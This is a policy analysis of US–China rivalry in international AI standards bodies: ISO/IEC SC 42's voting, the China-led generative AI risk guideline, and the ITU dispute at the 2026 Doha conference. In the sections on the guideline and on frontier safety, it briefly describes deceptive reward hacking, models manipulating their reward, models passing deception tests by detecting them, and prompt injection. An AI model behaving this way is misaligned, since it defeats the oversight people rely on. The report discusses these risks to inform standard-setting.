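| Convenors of the five main working groups | 2 | 5 | 40% |

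The voting rules strongly protect against a country taking control by sending more experts, because each country has one vote however many it sends. If all 49 P-members voted yes or no on a proposal, it would need 33 votes to pass. China, with 106 experts, would cast one of them and have to persuade 32 other countries. Even if every developing country in SC 42 sided with China, which is unlikely, that bloc would be only about a third of the membership, enough perhaps to block a draft but not to pass one.

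The rules protect the working groups less well. Experts there settle the text by consensus rather than by formal vote, and a country with over a hundred experts can follow every project and comment on every draft. A small national body may have one or two people for the whole subcommittee. It can still vote against a draft later, but it needs technical reasons, and may not have anyone with the time to find them. A convenor also has some discretion over the agenda and when to end a discussion. If China has gained influence beyond its single vote, it has probably done so in the working groups, which are the hardest stage for outsiders to observe.

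Large numbers of proposals could also exhaust other members. Participants in a US government study that Barrett cites complained of dozens of "low-quality proposals" in the ITU's standards sector. SC 42 has not shown the same pattern so far. Chinese experts lead five of its 61 current projects, far fewer than would be expected if China were proposing projects in bulk.

The US study concluded that Chinese state-backed participants had gained little effective influence in ISO and the IEC, despite taking part more and submitting more. This is useful evidence because Congress ordered the study and it drew on the views of American industry, which had a strong incentive to report Chinese manipulation. However, the study describes 2022. Since then, AI has become much more important to the US and Chinese governments, and China has gained a second working group in SC 42.

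China's rise also looks less dramatic when compared with the posts other countries hold. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still had 84 per cent of ISO's secretariats and convenorships in 2023, while China had about 11 or 12 per cent. At the IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. Barrett compared these posts with patents and scientific articles and found that China has fewer posts than its research output would suggest, while European countries have more. Chinese subsidies may inflate the patent and article counts, so the comparison is only a rough guide to a fair share.

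Counting delegates by country can also hide the influence of companies. Barrett gives the example of an American company with offices in several countries, whose employees could serve in each country's delegation. Companies such as Huawei have also hired experienced Western standards experts to represent them. The charge of capture would be much easier to test if SC 42 published its experts' employers and each national body's votes.

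### The brain–computer interface subcommittee

A decision by ISO in March 2022 gives the critics a better example than anything in SC 42. It concerned brain–computer interfaces, which let people control machines with brain signals and have medical, commercial and potentially military uses. JTC 1 had set up an advisory group, convened by Yuntao Yu of China, to study whether the field needed standards. Yu presented the group's findings and the plan for a new subcommittee in an online session on 10 November 2021, which ANSI advertised to Americans in *Join Web Session on Proposal for New Brain-Computer Interface Subcommittee* (2021). JTC 1 agreed to create the subcommittee at its plenary that month.

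The proposal still needed approval from the management boards of ISO and the IEC. At its March meeting, ISO's board provisionally approved the proposal despite "substantial comments and concerns" from its members and gave the secretariat to SAC. Before starting new work, the subcommittee had to clarify its scope and explain to both boards in June how it would deal with the concerns.

ISO did not publish these concerns, which may have been about China, the ethics of the technology or overlap with other committees. At the same meeting, the board was stricter with a Chinese proposal for a committee on heat supply networks, a much less sensitive subject. It postponed that decision and told SAC to find out whether an existing committee could do the work, then approved the committee in June and gave SAC the secretariat. The board's members evidently looked closely at the scope of Chinese proposals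 even when national security was not at stake.

Between March and June 2022, ISO's management board gave SAC, China's national standards body, the secretariats of at least four new committees and subcommittees, including ones on small hydropower plants and enhanced oil recovery. Each member of the board has one seat, so China could not outnumber the others. In 2024, ten of the 14 countries that Barrett lists on the board belonged to the OECD, which does not include China. If the board had a similar make-up in 2022, it could have refused. SAC had itself proposed at least two of the four. Countries that propose a new committee are often willing to pay for its secretariat, and there may be no rival offer.

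The brain–computer interface subcommittee, SC 43, evidently satisfied the boards, since it went on to develop standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43's *SC 43 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists Yu as chair, with a Chinese committee manager. At the subcommittee's fifth plenary, in Sydney in September 2024, members agreed to send a draft reference architecture to the committee stage. They approved all resolutions unanimously except where noted, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43's *Resolutions approved at the 5th Plenary Meeting of JTC 1/SC 43* (2024). ISO has provisionally listed later meetings in Hamburg, the United Kingdom and Singapore, so Western countries seem willing to host a Chinese-led committee in a sensitive field.

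Yu led the study, presented the case for a subcommittee and then became its chair. Each step followed the rules and was open to other countries. But by the time ISO's board members raised their concerns, a group under Chinese leadership had already examined the technology's uses, its terminology and the standards it might need. The board could refuse the proposal or attach conditions, but a country that wanted to define the field differently would have had to join the work much earlier.

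## A China-led guideline on generative AI risks, and the subcommittee's other safety work

In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that China and several other countries had jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI. According to Xinhua, the regulator called it the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. The guideline comes closer than anything else in SC 42 to addressing catastrophic AI risks, but it was still a committee draft in May 2026.

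### From China's proposal to a committee draft

The guideline is ISO/IEC TS 25568 (TS stands for technical specification). The earliest version of the proposal, SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names China's national body as proposer and Qing An of the Chinese technology company Alibaba as project leader, but names no co-editor from another country.

A planning group within SC 42's working group on trustworthiness developed the proposal, and SC 42 then held a preliminary ballot on whether to launch the project. It passed by 23 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, according to Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024). The formal ballot, which an American office sent out, opened that October. The ballot form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists SC 42 itself as the proposer instead of China's SAC, and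 the subcommittee's American committee manager as the contact. An was still the project leader.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| SAC's first proposal form | – | 8 April 2024 |
| Formal ballot | – | 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025 |
| Start of work | 27 January 2025 | 12 February 2025 |
| Committee draft | 20 August 2025 | 8 May 2026 |
| Publication | 20 January 2027 | Around October 2027, if the later stages take as long as planned |

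The public project entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* lists the date of the committee draft. By that date, the project was almost nine months late.

The regulator's statement that several countries took part is credible. A new project needs experts from at least five countries, so at least four besides China must have offered some. DIN and BSI, the British standards body, list the guideline under the German and British national committees on AI, and the convenor of the working group is Irish. Europeans can therefore shape the text, although it is unclear how much of it they have written or whether any Americans have helped to draft it.

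### Who objects to new projects

Filip did not name the six members that voted against the guideline. Even if they included the United States and its allies, China's sponsorship may not have been the reason. SC 42's other votes from that period suggest that Western members object to many new projects, whoever proposes them. At its October 2024 plenary in Versailles, SC 42 considered six requests to open a formal ballot on a new project. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records who objected.

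| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | UK, US |
| Removing personal details from training data | India | US |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK |
| Framework for human–machine teaming | Japan | None |
| Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US |

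The United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four of the six projects, but only one had a Chinese editor. Two of the Indian projects drew more objections than the Chinese one. At the previous plenary, only the United States objected to a Korean project on lightweight AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) shows that members at that same meeting unanimously supported a ballot on a standard for measuring AI performance that had one Chinese and one American co-editor.

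The resolutions do not give reasons for the objections. The United Kingdom also objected to giving two late projects more time, so the British and Americans may have thought SC 42 was taking on too much work. Politics may still have influenced some votes, but these objections do not single out China. Neither the British nor the American objection stopped the Chinese project on describing models, which by December 2025 was one of five unfinished projects led by Chinese experts.

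### What the guideline covers

A draft outline of the guideline, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, lists eight objectives that an organisation should consider when it looks for risks:

1. human autonomy
2. no catastrophic threat from generated knowledge
3. no large-scale incitement or deception
4. accuracy
5. privacy and copyright
6. transparency and accountability
7. fairness
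8. security

The drafters saw the second and fourth objectives as new for generative AI and the rest as familiar ones that needed refining or had become more important.

Frontier AI safety researchers would recognize several of these risks. Under human autonomy, the outline lists "uncontrollable model autonomy" and gives the example of deceptive reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a higher reward by behaving differently when people are supervising it. Under catastrophic threats, it includes models that ease access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or that help with hacking and malware. It notes that generative AI can already find vulnerabilities in computer systems and write code to exploit them. An employee of a Chinese company put these risks into an ISO proposal in 2024, and most members that voted wanted to proceed. This is good evidence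 that national bodies from rival countries can at least agree that such risks belong in a standard.

The outline then lists what could go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from first plans to retirement, and who should deal with it. It identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, as a new source of risk because a model might learn to manipulate the reward.

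Two passages in the outline could cause disputes between countries or weaken the guideline. Under accuracy, the outline calls for generated content to "align with mainstream social values". Each government could interpret that phrase to suit itself, which would make it easier to agree on but would also let a censor cite it. The outline also makes regulators and the companies that offer a model as a service or product responsible for malicious use, but leaves out the developers of the underlying models. The drafters argued that bad users are difficult to control at the level of the model and that controlling them is mainly the provider's job. But developers decide what goes into the training data, whether to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and whether to release it at all. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without going through a provider.

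The largest gap was in the chapters on analysing risks, treating them and choosing controls, which had headings but no text. An outline can be incomplete, and the experts have had well over a year to fill this one in. In December 2026 Jia Yijun of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told 人民日报海外版 that the guideline turned risk analysis, treatment and controls into practical instructions that companies could use when developing and testing models. If so, the missing chapters now have content, but the outline does not show how demanding that content is.

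### What SC 42's other safety documents ask for

SAC justified the guideline partly by listing gaps in existing standards. It pointed out that, of the two most important standards, ISO/IEC 42001 (management systems) contained no controls specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management) contained no objectives or sources of risk specific to it. The table below lists the actions called for in these and SC 42's other main safety projects.

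| Document or project | Latest known status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Published 2023 | An organisation must set up, run and keep improving a system for managing its AI |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Published 2023 | An organisation should make AI risks part of its normal risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Published 2025 | An organisation should identify, evaluate and document how an AI system may affect people and society |
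| ISO/IEC TS 22440, functional safety (three parts) | In development, September 2025 | Engineers must meet requirements when AI is part of a safety function, or when a safety function protects people from an AI system |
| ISO/IEC 42119, testing (a series) | In development, September 2025 | Testers would get common terms and methods for checking AI systems |
| Reporting of AI incidents | New work, September 2025 | Not yet clear |
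| Security of model inference | Chinese proposal, December 2026 | Companies that run large models for customers would follow a common security framework |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 and the first part of the functional safety series set requirements for organisations or engineers that build or use AI. The other documents mostly give advice or are too early in development to tell whether they will set requirements.

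Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and in July 2025 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence of those auditors. Certification makes ISO/IEC 42001 the easiest of these documents for a customer or regulator to use. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. A certified developer could have clear responsibilities, good records and regular reviews, and still release a model that helps people make weapons, if nobody had tested it for that.

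Functional safety is an older engineering discipline concerned with systems that prevent accidents, such as a sensor that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. The new series covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety systems that guard against an AI's mistakes, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The approach is well suited to factories and vehicles, where engineers can usually describe the accident they want to prevent, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people can use for purposes its developer never considered.

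The testing series began in October 2024 with an overview and a document on verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose). In its 2025 business plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 expected work within about three years on testing machine learning systems that do not keep learning after release. It expected tests for systems that do keep learning to be at least five years away. The plan also lists reporting of AI incidents as new work, but does not define an incident or specify who would report it or receive the report. Another project, on logging events in AI systems, could supply some of the evidence for such reports.

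China's proposal on model inference covers the stage when a finished model answers users. It divides the threats among the model's inputs, the inference service, the model's outputs and the underlying infrastructure, according to 人民日报海外版. Examples include prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model, and leaks of one customer's data to another. Protection against these threats is useful to nearly every company that sells access to a model, but it would do little to stop a paying customer from using the service normally for a dangerous purpose.

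SC 42's work on human control is further along. Chinese experts led ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, on the controllability of automated AI systems. SC 42 is extending it with guidance, under a Japanese editor, on how people should monitor and control AI throughout its life. By contrast, in October 2024 Filip listed "Safety (in general)" among the subjects the trustworthiness group had yet to cover.

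### Comparison with frontier AI safety

Frontier AI safety depends partly on tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for model weights, thresholds for stopping, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour. SC 42 has started on some of these, but only by naming the problem.

| Need | What SC 42 has | What it could standardise now | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The guideline's outline names weapons and hacking, but has no test | How to design a study and report its results | How well a result predicts real harm |
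| Protection of model weights | A brief mention in the outline | Access controls, monitoring and secure storage | How much protection is enough against a government |
| Thresholds for stopping | No project named in the 2025 plan | A duty to set thresholds in advance and name who decides | Where the thresholds should be |
| Detection of deceptive behaviour | The outline names it as a risk, but has no test | Definitions and ways of reporting results | Whether any test can rule it out |

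Protecting model weights is the clearest missed opportunity. It depends largely on ordinary computer security, which standards committees understand well, and doesn't require predicting how a model will behave. The outline lists "Lack of protection of model" as a risk at deployment, but adds only that the risk is the same as for conventional AI. That understates the problem, because a thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards. The infrastructure section of China's proposal on inference may cover part of this problem.

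A joint committee might avoid the subject of model theft because it is politically awkward. Chinese intelligence services are among the most capable likely thieves of an American model, and Chinese developers have similar reasons to fear American intelligence services. Experts from the two countries could agree on basic measures against criminals, but they would be reluctant to tell each other how they defend against a state.

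A committee could standardise how to test for dangerous capabilities before anyone agrees on what counts as passing. It could specify a comparison group, rules for choosing participants and what a developer must report. That would make results from Chinese and American laboratories easier to compare. Setting a pass mark now would be much riskier, because a company might meet it and treat its model as safe even if the test had missed the danger.

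Even a good test method would not settle who should run the test. ISO tries to keep its standards neutral about whether a company checks itself or hires someone else. In 2024, SC 42's experts removed a mention of self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope of a project on AI that nudges people's behaviour. Filip's report gives this neutrality as the reason. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities would probably have to be neutral too, so any requirement for an independent evaluator would have to come from regulators or customers.

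A threshold for stopping work depends on uncertain science and on how much risk to accept, and a committee can't settle the second by technical argument. But it could require developers to write down, before training, what result would make them stop, who would decide, and what evidence would allow work to resume. This requirement would fit easily into a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. It would also expose differences between companies, since one could set a far higher threshold than another and still comply.

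Deceptive behaviour is the hardest of the four to standardise. A test for it has to catch models that behave well only because they are being tested, so a clean result might mean that the model is honest or that it detected the test. A standard based on today's methods could give false reassurance for years. It would be safer to start by standardising terms, and the outline already gives a usable description of one form of deception.

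SC 42 may also lack the right people. In October 2024 Filip reported that experts had cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because nobody had contributed enough material. ISO's list of official partners for SC 42 includes the European Commission, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, but no government AI safety institute or association of frontier developers. Staff from safety institutes and frontier developers can still take part through national bodies.

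### How long one standard takes

ISO/IEC TS 12791, on reducing unwanted bias, illustrates SC 42's pace relative to AI development. Members approved the project on 14 February 2022, and ISO published the document 32 months later, in October 2024.

During those months, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 as part of ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023, and its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. That is three generations, or about one every 11 months. There were four if GPT-4o counts separately. Anthropic released its first Claude model and two more numbered generations in the same period.

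The document covers classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). It was still relevant when it appeared, since banks and hospitals still use AI for both. But members had settled on its subject nine months before ChatGPT's release, and by publication the models that most worried safety researchers performed other tasks.

Part of the delay came from SC 42's decision to extend the schedule to 36 months so that it could hold a second vote on the draft together with the European committee on AI. The second draft passed by 28 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions. A faster process might have produced a document that Europe then rewrote. Safety standards meant to work across rival blocs are useful only if the blocs agree on them, and reaching agreement takes time.

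The official timeline also excludes the work before approval. For the generative AI guideline, ten months passed between SAC's first form and the start of the project. OpenAI released o1 before the formal ballot, and GPT-5 while the experts were still writing the working draft.

Even work on basic vocabulary has been slow. In April 2024, SC 42 set itself a deadline of October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, to publish an amendment on generative AI to its terminology standard. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines generative AI as the research and development of generative AI systems and their uses, so the term's meaning depends mostly on how those systems are defined. The guideline's outline relies on this amendment for its terms.

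SC 42 could cut about 12 weeks from the delay by switching to a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that does not need a formal proposal ballot. The delay also matters less for subjects that change slowly. Advice on who should approve a release may stay useful through several generations of models, while a set of test questions may become too easy before the committee finishes its first draft.

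SC 42's plans for more general AI are vaguer still. The working group on computational approaches, which has a Chinese convenor, lists a "potential AGI related topic" as five or more years away. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Counting from September 2025, the group would take up this topic in late 2030 at the earliest, and a standard could take almost three more years. The entry doesn't mention safety. China's mirror committee may want to move sooner. SESEC reported that in July 2025 the committee planned to promote its AI benchmarks internationally, including ways of evaluating AGI.

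### Do rival blocs adopt the same standards?

The European bodies published the risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, without changes as CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). In October 2025, China instead published its own standard on assessing companies' ability to manage AI risks. It drew on ISO/IEC 23894 to describe the process, but added its own risk levels and a numerical assessment method. According to SESEC, the Chinese standard neither adopts nor modifies the ISO text.

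The terminology standard has been more widely adopted, with European and Chinese editions. China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Countries may find it easier to share definitions and general management methods than rules for deciding how risky a product is, which would explain this pattern. American adoption is harder to trace because US companies can use an ISO standard without a national body republishing it.

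Fan Kefeng's claim that EU bodies had adopted the data-quality standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, needs more caution, because Fan did not name the bodies or give a date or a European reference number, and European confirmation is hard to find. Adoption is still plausible, since Europe has adopted other SC 42 standards. Fan also made the much stronger claim that the standard has become an important reference for compliance. A company that follows a European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the AI Act only if the European Commission has formally recognised the standard for that purpose. Republishing an ISO text is not enough, and Filip noted in 2024 that SC 42 needed more standards with verifiable requirements if regulators were to use them in this way.

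China may not adopt the generative AI guideline that it is leading. At a meeting of its mirror committee in December 2025, experts discussed a national standard on the same subject. The standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, were also working on the ISO text and planned to borrow its framework. But an Alibaba Cloud expert said the ISO document's technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China, and that the changes would be too large for the national standard to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the experts wanted to publish the national standard before ISO finished its guideline.

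This is hard to reconcile with Jia's later statement that Chinese AI companies could cite the international guideline directly, though they might use one text abroad and the other at home. If China does publish its own version, Chinese and Western developers could share a list of risks but follow different instructions for dealing with them. A shared list would still help them discuss an incident, but neither side could tell from it whether the other had tested its models properly.

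## The US–China dispute over the ITU's role in AI

In the ITU, the American and Chinese governments argue directly over whether the organisation should work on AI governance at all, whereas in SC 42 they stay in the background while their experts argue mostly over the text of drafts. Two weeks before the Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed to forbid the ITU from working on AI governance.

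### Why the rivalry is sharper in the ITU

Late objections to an ISO draft have to be technical, but an ITU delegate can argue that a subject lies outside the ITU's mandate. The Plenipotentiary Conference can also change what the ITU works on by amending a resolution, so a government can try to end its work on a whole subject without opposing each draft standard.

The United States also has a weaker position in the ITU than in SC 42, where ANSI runs the secretariat. It has one vote among 194, and most of the other members are developing countries. The ITU trains these countries' officials and helps them build networks. Its recommendations are free, while ISO sells most of its standards. A ministry with few engineers may copy an ITU recommendation into a regulation or a tender, which favours companies whose products already match it.

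### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, Chinese state-owned telecoms companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's standards sector to start planning a new design for the internet's basic protocols, which they called New IP. The existing Internet Protocol (IP) sets out how computers address data and pass it from one network to another. Huawei's engineers argued that it would struggle to connect very different networks, such as those linking satellites and factory machines, and could not guarantee that data would arrive within a fixed time, as remote surgery might require. New IP would have allowed addresses of varying length and let each packet of data carry instructions on how the network should treat it.

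The Internet Engineering Task Force, the voluntary body that maintains the internet's protocols, replied in March 2020 that existing protocols could evolve to meet these needs and that its groups were already working on many of these needs. It warned that a second set of protocols would duplicate this work and could leave networks unable to connect to each other. The Internet Society and RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected.

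Western governments also objected on political grounds. The Financial Times reported that month that Britain, Sweden and the United States feared the design would give states and network operators more control over users, for example through a command to cut off all data to or from a particular address. Huawei said New IP responded to technical needs and had no such control built in.

ITU study groups discussed parts of the plan during 2020 but had not agreed to take it up by the end of the year. New IP went no further there under that name, though related ideas returned later under other labels. A country can therefore bring an ambitious plan to the ITU with the support of its government and largest companies and still fail because too many others object. But New IP was easy to oppose, because the protocols it would have replaced already worked and an experienced organisation maintained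 them. No single body has the same authority over AI safety, so opponents of an ITU standard for it would find it harder to show that another body was already doing the job.

### Facial recognition standards

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. It noted that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and that Chinese companies were selling surveillance equipment in many of the same countries. Critics complained that some drafts went beyond technical specifications by recommending uses for the technology.

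The work had an ordinary commercial justification. A city that buys cameras from one company and software from another needs them to work together, and a standard can make that possible. Western companies put most of their effort into other standards bodies, so the Chinese companies faced little competition in the ITU on this subject.

These proposals were harder to oppose than New IP. A government could campaign against a redesign of the internet, but requirements for camera systems pass through a specialist study group that few ministers know about. The effect of the standards is also hard to judge, because many of the governments concerned might have bought Chinese cameras without them.

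### The American position

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the ITU among the international bodies that had proposed ways of governing AI. The administration said it supported work with like-minded countries, but complained that too many international efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in the standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence, and did not propose leaving those bodies.

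That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States then took a similar position on the ITU as a whole. Its *Proposed Updates to the ITU Strategic Plan (Resolution 71 Annex 1)* (2025), a contribution to the group preparing the plan for 2028 to 2031, called for revisions "to focus on ITU's core mission and goals".

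In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake and that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. The same day, an official in the State Department bureau that runs US missions to UN agencies told staff to make the change in all "documents and positions", according to *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Trump had also rejected greater government oversight of AI, arguing that it would hinder the industry and that the country needed to stay ahead of China.

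### The Chinese position

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. The Chinese government described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and called for developing countries to have an equal voice. It wanted the ITU, ISO and the IEC to help produce technical standards faster, including safety standards. It also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization alongside these bodies.

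China's diplomats continued this campaign in 2026. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that a vice-minister of science and technology promoted China's part in UN-led AI frameworks at a UN meeting on 5 May. They see the 2025 plan as one of a series of initiatives, after others in 2023 and 2024, that have won China support in developing countries. They acknowledge that Chinese engagement may have been more performance than substance so far, but think it has still brought diplomatic gains. They advise Washington to take part in multilateral frameworks and shape them. This is close to the Action Plan's position on standards bodies but hard to reconcile with closing down the ITU's work on governance.

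Wong and Fedasiuk also point out that China's government has a broader idea of AI safety than most Western researchers. A safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. A government could therefore support an ITU standard on "safe" AI either to prevent weapons misuse or to keep models from giving politically forbidden answers. American suspicion of Chinese safety proposals has some basis, but Chinese experts also write about weapons and loss of control, as in the risk guideline that China's national body proposed in SC 42.

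An Asia-Pacific draft resolution would have covered ITU standards work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, a page from APT, the region's telecoms organisation, lists a lead contact for the draft at China Telecom and assisting contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran. China was thus able to work on AI safety language with India, a rival in many other fields. The ITU's standardization assembly adopted a resolution on AI in New Delhi in 2024, but it is unclear whether it includes any of the draft's wording.

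### What the ITU was already doing

The United States helped create the ITU's mandate on AI, which it later tried to narrow. In *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (September 2022), Canada and the United States proposed the ITU's first Plenipotentiary resolution on AI, for the Bucharest conference. They wanted the ITU to help countries build networks that could support AI and to study how AI could make networks more efficient. Their draft would also have limited this work to the ITU's "mandate and core competencies" in telecommunications.

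The conference merged this draft with a European one and adopted the result, which kept the limit, as Resolution 214. But the resolution, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), does not mention safety, risk, ethics or regulation. It omits the North American draft's reference to other organisations' guidance on "trustworthy AI", and says only that AI in telecommunications brings "both opportunities and challenges".

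The ITU's AI work grew well beyond what those words suggest. By March 2026 it had published or was developing more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Many are narrowly technical, on subjects such as image coding and the quality of phone calls. The study group on security, however, was developing standards for AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. These standards dealt with threats to agents, ways of establishing trust and how to identify agents. An agent that could not hide its identity or use another's would be easier to control, so this work has some value for frontier safety.

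The ITU had also moved into AI governance. It provided the secretariat for two new UN processes with UNESCO and the office of the UN's technology envoy. These were a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the ITU scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. It also ran a course in which officials drew up five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries. Participants from 33 countries attended the first session. The ITU's staff had asked for more money to expand the AI programme.

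Many developing countries wanted this help. At the ITU's 2025 development conference in Baku, members adopted a resolution on AI, apparently the one described in MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Egypt had proposed that the ITU provide technical assistance and training, especially to developing nations, and it secured consensus after answering concerns from regional groups and individual countries. If the ITU's mandate were narrowed, these governments would lose this assistance as well as a forum for debate.

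### Six proposals for Doha

Six proposals to amend Resolution 214 reached the Doha conference. The American proposal appeared on 25 October 2026 as the tenth of 14 addenda in the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

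| | US–Canadian draft, 2022 | Resolution 214 as adopted, 2022 | US proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence |
| Limit on the ITU's work | Within its mandate and core competencies | Within its mandate and core competencies | No support for AI governance, regulation or ethics |
| Treatment of concerns | Noted other bodies' guidance on trustworthy AI | Noted "opportunities and challenges" | Would remove references to shared concerns |

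Rutkowski wanted to keep the resolution, so this is an opponent's account, but the proposed change of name matches the State Department's instruction. The change would have caused confusion, because the text deals largely with AI in phone networks and safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

The proposed ban was a much larger change than the new name. In 2022 the United States had asked the ITU to keep to its own field, but that field could arguably include advice on governing AI in telecommunications. The 2026 proposal would have removed this ambiguity by naming the subjects the ITU had to avoid. Depending on how members interpreted the ban, the ITU might have had to give up its training course on AI governance and its part in the UN dialogue. It could probably still have written standards on identifying AI agents, if members accepted these as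 ordinary security work.

China submitted its proposal together with India and Viet Nam. The other four proposals came from the African and Arab groups, Australia and CEPT, an organisation of European telecoms authorities. Rutkowski called all five modest. By his account, the United States wanted a far more radical change than China did, and neither Europe nor Australia had joined the American proposal.

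### What the conference decided

The governments in Doha agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists the priorities as AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise in developing countries. The United States therefore probably did not get everything it had asked for. But it may still have got some of it, because the ITU can expand its work on technical standards while accepting new limits on its work on governance.

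The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, on 27 November but restricted access to authorised users. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether Resolution 214 still refers to artificial intelligence or whether it now excludes any subject. They also cannot tell whether members voted on the American amendment or negotiated a compromise, or what became of the proposal from China, India and Viet Nam.

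Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts. That figure is weak evidence of states' positions on AI, because each state signs the whole package, which also covers topics such as satellites and submarine cables, and can attach reservations to parts it dislikes. A government might also have left without signing for reasons unrelated to the content.

Fiona Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet governance, was optimistic about the conference. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), she argued that overt battles over the internet between democracies and Russia and China appeared to be fading. This may be true of the older dispute over who runs the internet's address system, although members still disagreed before Doha about whether to reopen negotiations on a telecommunications treaty. Her argument fits AI less well. She wrote a week before the conference ended,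 when the United States had just proposed a tighter restriction on the ITU's AI work than the one it had sought in 2022.

### An American head without a Chinese challenger

On 12 November the members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American Secretary-General, unopposed for a term that runs until the end of 2030. She received 164 of the 173 votes cast and needed 83, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). Since 83 is the smallest majority of 164, the other nine ballots were probably blank or invalid.

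China therefore voted for an American, cast a ballot that did not count, or did not vote. It also did not put up a rival or persuade a friendly state to do so. In 2022, by contrast, Bogdan-Martin faced a Russian opponent whom China supported, according to some diplomats.

This is good evidence that China will tolerate an American at the head of the ITU in normal times, but China gave up little. Incumbents are often re-elected unopposed, as Bogdan-Martin's Chinese predecessor, Houlin Zhao, was in 2018. A challenger would probably have lost, and China also had to consider its own candidacies for the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. It won seats on both four days later, as did the United States.

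China also had little reason to fear that Bogdan-Martin would carry out Washington's AI policy. A Secretary-General works for all the members, and under her leadership the ITU expanded the programme the United States wanted to cut back. Xinhua reported that in her opening speech in Doha she urged countries to cooperate more closely on AI and said it was a problem for the international community that technologies develop faster than institutions can adapt. She seems closer to Beijing than to her own government on whether the ITU should help with that problem.

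The re-election would be a stronger sign of political insulation if it had come during a serious US–China crisis, but Trump had received Xi Jinping in Washington only seven weeks earlier. If the two governments had broken off relations, the American candidate, who ran unopposed, would have been an obvious target for China even if it expected to lose.

### Joint work with ISO and the IEC

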